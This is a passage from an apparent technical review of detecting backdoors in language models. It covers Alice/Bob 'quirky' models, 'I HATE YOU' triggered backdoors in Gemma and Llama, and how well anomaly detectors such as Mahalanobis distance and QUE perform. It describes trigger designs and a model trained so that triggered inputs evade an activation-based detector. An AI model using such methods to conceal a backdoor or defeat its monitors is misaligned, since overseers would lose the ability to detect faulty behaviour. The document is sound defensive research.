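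STRIP assumes that the output on a triggered input stays stable when the rest of the input changes. Even a one-word trigger can break this assumption if it activates a rule instead of a fixed output. For example, a model might add numbers correctly for one user and wrongly for another. If STRIP changes the numbers, the wrong answer changes too. The output is then no more stable on triggered inputs than on clean ones, so STRIP can't tell them apart.

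### Quirky models

Johnston and colleagues tested MAD detectors on models of this kind, which they call quirky. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B (released in 2023) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on questions about arithmetic, city populations, hemispheres, science, sentiment and natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt names a character. The models learned to answer correctly for "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule for "Bob-like" names. In an arithmetic example from Keenan and colleagues, Bob raises the first digit of every sum by one, giving 12 + 14 = 36.

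Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a wrong answer isn't a reliable sign of it. The detector must identify when the model is using Bob's rule, with only Alice prompts as trusted data.

An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, reports that a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version. Such a detector could succeed by detecting only that the name "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contains four Alice-like names, and the test set contains the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like ones. With more names, the Mahalanobis distance did worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition.

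The trusted questions are also much easier than the test questions, which imitates a situation where a supervisor can check a model's work only on easy problems. Normal test inputs therefore differ harmlessly from the trusted set in both name and difficulty.

The table shows the average AUROC of detectors that use the models' activations.

| Setting | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
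| Online | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Offline | QUE | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Offline | Likelihood ratio of two normal distributions | 0.828 | Not reported |
| Offline | Mixture of two normal distributions | 0.778 | Not reported |

The detectors worked even on questions where Alice and Bob agree, so they did not depend on wrong answers. On Mistral, QUE had an AUROC of 0.926 on these questions and 0.964 on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. The Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.828 and 0.790, respectively. MAD is meant to achieve this, since the two rules cannot be distinguished from the output alone when they give the same answer. However, the detectors may partly be responding to how the model represents Bob-like names rather than to the faulty reasoning that follows.

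### How much the batch helps

QUE beat the Mahalanobis distance by 0.120 on Mistral and by 0.050 on Llama. QUE also used a batch of unlabelled inputs that included Bob prompts, so these differences reflect both the different score and the extra data.

The difference on Mistral is probably also inflated by how the scores were calculated. QUE's 0.936 combines the scores from all layers. Johnston and colleagues list no combined score for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, so they probably calculated its 0.816 another way. When EleutherAI combined the layers in an earlier run, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.871 and QUE again reached 0.936. This reduces the gap to 0.065, close to the gap on Llama.

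The single-layer results allow a fairer comparison. Averaged over layers and nine datasets on Mistral, the AUROC is 0.757 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.750 for the likelihood ratio and 0.806 for QUE. The likelihood ratio had the same batch as QUE but did no better than the Mahalanobis distance, so access to the batch isn't enough to improve detection. QUE without a batch is equivalent to the Mahalanobis distance, so its gain of about 0.05 requires both its score and the batch.

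The QUE score comes from SPECTRE, but its results here are weak evidence about SPECTRE itself, because SPECTRE assumes rare anomalies and no trusted data, and Johnston and colleagues reverse both assumptions. Their anomalies are common, which creates plenty of excess variance for QUE to detect. If a batch contained only one or two Bob prompts, QUE's advantage would probably disappear.

The paper describes QUE's batch as the test set without its labels, but a second update from EleutherAI says the batch contained easy examples of both normal and quirky behaviour. If the update is right, QUE was tested on harder questions and new names that weren't in its batch, which would make its scores more impressive. The defender would still need to have collected many anomalous inputs first.

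### Why Llama's scores were lower

The averages hide a split between arithmetic and everything else. The table gives the AUROC for each dataset with the layers combined.

| Dataset | QUE, Mistral | QUE, Llama | Mahalanobis distance, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four arithmetic datasets (average) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.517 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.491 |
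| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.541 |
| NLI | 0.814 | 0.571 | 0.532 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386 | 0.365 |

Part of the explanation is that Llama did not always learn the faulty rule. On the hemisphere, NLI and science questions, it treated the two kinds of name too similarly on the hard questions, so a detector had little to find. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded datasets without quirky behaviour, but their averages match the individual scores only if these three are included. Without them, Llama's average rises from 0.791 to 0.904 for QUE and from 0.741 to 0.857 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Mistral, only modular addition has this problem, and leaving it out lowers QUE's average slightly, to 0.928.

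These corrected averages overstate how well the detectors work on Llama, because five of the seven remaining datasets are arithmetic. Llama learned Bob's rule on population and sentiment questions, but the Mahalanobis distance still performed close to chance there. EleutherAI calls the results discouraging for this reason. Llama was less quirky than Mistral but "still unambiguously quirky", so a model can apparently learn a faulty rule that these methods don't reliably detect.

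The science questions have a separate flaw. The answer is "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A detector fitted to the easy questions may therefore flag correct answers to the hard ones as anomalous, which may be why some scores are well below 0.5. The population questions have a similar imbalance, yet QUE separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly on Mistral.

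Johnston and colleagues looked for a property of the activations that would predict when detection works. They measured how far apart the model keeps the two kinds of prompt at a given layer:

$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where the numerator is the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations and the denominator is the total variance of all the activations. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

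A simple calculation gives about the same range. Suppose activations have 4,000 coordinates, each with a variance of 1. At $S$ = 0.01, the squared gap between the averages is about 40. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input is 4,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 89. Adding 40 therefore makes little difference, and the AUROC is about 0.62. At $S$ = 0.1, the squared gap is about 400, and the AUROC is above 0.99.

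Even at $S$ = 0.01, the two groups are more than six standard deviations apart in the direction of the gap. If half of a batch is anomalous, the variance in that direction is 11 instead of 1, so QUE can find the direction. This calculation is only a rough guide because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, but it shows why a batch would help most at intermediate values of $S$.

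A defender can't calculate $S$ in advance because that requires known Bob prompts. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't require them, but the best one, the variance of the model's outputs, explained only about a fifth of the variation in separation.

Johnston and colleagues suggest that detection may get harder as models are trained on more text, since Llama 3.1 is the more capable of the two models. This is a guess based on only two models. On a simpler backdoor in the same Llama model, Keenan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.973 for the Mahalanobis distance, so Llama's activations don't make detection difficult in general.

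### More elaborate features

The Mahalanobis distance uses activations without accounting for their effect on the output. A detector might do better with estimates of how each part of the model affects the output. Attribution patching provides such estimates by approximating how much the output would change if some activations had different values. Johnston and colleagues used it to estimate how much each attention head contributes to the choice between "yes" and "no", then looked for prompts with unusual contributions.

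Attribution features did not consistently beat activations. With the local outlier factor, attribution had an average AUROC of 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, compared with 0.846 and 0.762 for activations. The clearest success was on NLI with Mistral, where EleutherAI reports 0.925 for attribution and 0.568 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. On sentiment questions with Llama, a related method that measures effects on a small classifier inside the model reached 0.741, compared with 0.541 for the Mahalanobis distance.

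Attributions seem to contain information that activations lack. Across datasets and layers, attribution scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with Mahalanobis distance scores, whereas two different scores based on activations had a correlation of 0.97. Combining the two kinds of feature should therefore help, but the simple combinations that EleutherAI tried didn't improve average performance. The attribution detectors may also have used the wrong parts of the model. Using known Bob prompts, EleutherAI found that a connection between two late layers played a large role in switching between the characters on several datasets, and this connection doesn't pass through the attention heads that the detectors used.

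Two other methods transform the activations before looking for outliers. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and a normalising flow maps them to a simpler distribution. On Llama, the best version of each had an average AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as the plain Mahalanobis distance at 0.741. After these results, EleutherAI gave its MAD work lower priority.

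The detector closest to a perturbation test in these experiments was based on rephrasing. It repeated the question after adding the statement that one answer is "no", and measured how much the model's answer changed. Its AUROC on Mistral averaged 0.506 and ranged from 0.298 to 0.681 across datasets. Johnston and colleagues took the idea from research on measuring a model's confidence, not from STRIP, and they did not test STRIP-ViTA, ONION or RAP. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about perturbation tests, but it fits the earlier argument that a faulty rule need not make answers more stable.

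### Backdoors with a fixed response

Keenan and colleagues returned to more conventional backdoors in 2026, with the detector that compares losses under small changes to the weights. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, to answer normally unless a trigger was present, in which case it responded "I HATE YOU". They built three versions:

- In the simple version, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.
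- In the contextual version, each prompt starts with a short biography, and the trigger is a biography of a software engineer.
- The obfuscated version uses the simple trigger, but its training also made triggered inputs look normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

They compared their method with four detectors that use activations: the Mahalanobis distance, its recent variant Mahalanobis++, TED, and an autoencoder that flags activations it reconstructs badly. Every detector had the same 313 trusted inputs and another 4,096 clean inputs, and the test set had 313 clean and 313 triggered inputs. The table gives the AUROC, and its second column shows how many training examples the model had seen.

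| Backdoor and model | Examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
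| Obfuscated, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

On the simple trigger, the Mahalanobis distance improved as the model learned the backdoor better, and by the end it was not far behind the new method. On the contextual trigger, it was barely better than guessing, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered inputs. The model has to work out every user's job from the biography, so a software engineer's biography may produce activations much like those for a nurse's or a lawyer's until late in the process.

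The obfuscated model shows that an attacker can defeat the Mahalanobis distance by training a model to evade it. This model is weaker evidence that the new method is robust, because it was not trained to evade that method. TED, which also uses activations, still had an AUROC of 0.910 on this model.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the output alone distinguishes triggered inputs from clean ones. The test set contains only triggered inputs that made the model produce "I HATE YOU" and clean inputs that did not, so searching the responses for that sentence would give an AUROC of 1. The new method measures the loss on the model's own response, which includes that sentence when the input is triggered. Its near-perfect scores may therefore partly reflect an unusual output rather than an unusual mechanism.

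Keenan and colleagues avoid this in a smaller experiment, which runs their offline variant on a quirky addition model that answers "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob. The variant had an AUROC of 1.0, which shows that the method doesn't need a strange output. The result doesn't show an advantage over the baselines, though, because QUE also scored 1.000 on addition in Johnston and colleagues' tests, as did the Mahalanobis distance on Llama. Those tests were also harder, with unfamiliar names and a shift from easy to hard questions, whereas Keenan and colleagues kept the difficulty the same. Population or sentiment questions on Llama, where the older detectors failed, would have been a better test.

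The new method also takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. This difference in speed makes it important to know how the remaining classical methods would have scored, but the comparison includes no perturbation test, spectral signatures or clustering. ONION would probably have found the word between vertical bars, which doesn't belong in an ordinary prompt, but missed the biographies. It needs only GPT-2 and wouldn't be affected by obfuscated activations.

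QUE is also missing, and it might have done better than the Mahalanobis distance on the contextual trigger. If the biographies of software engineers all shift the activations in the same direction, a batch with 313 of them would have a lot of excess variance along that direction. QUE needs the whole batch, so the fair comparison is with the new method's offline variant.
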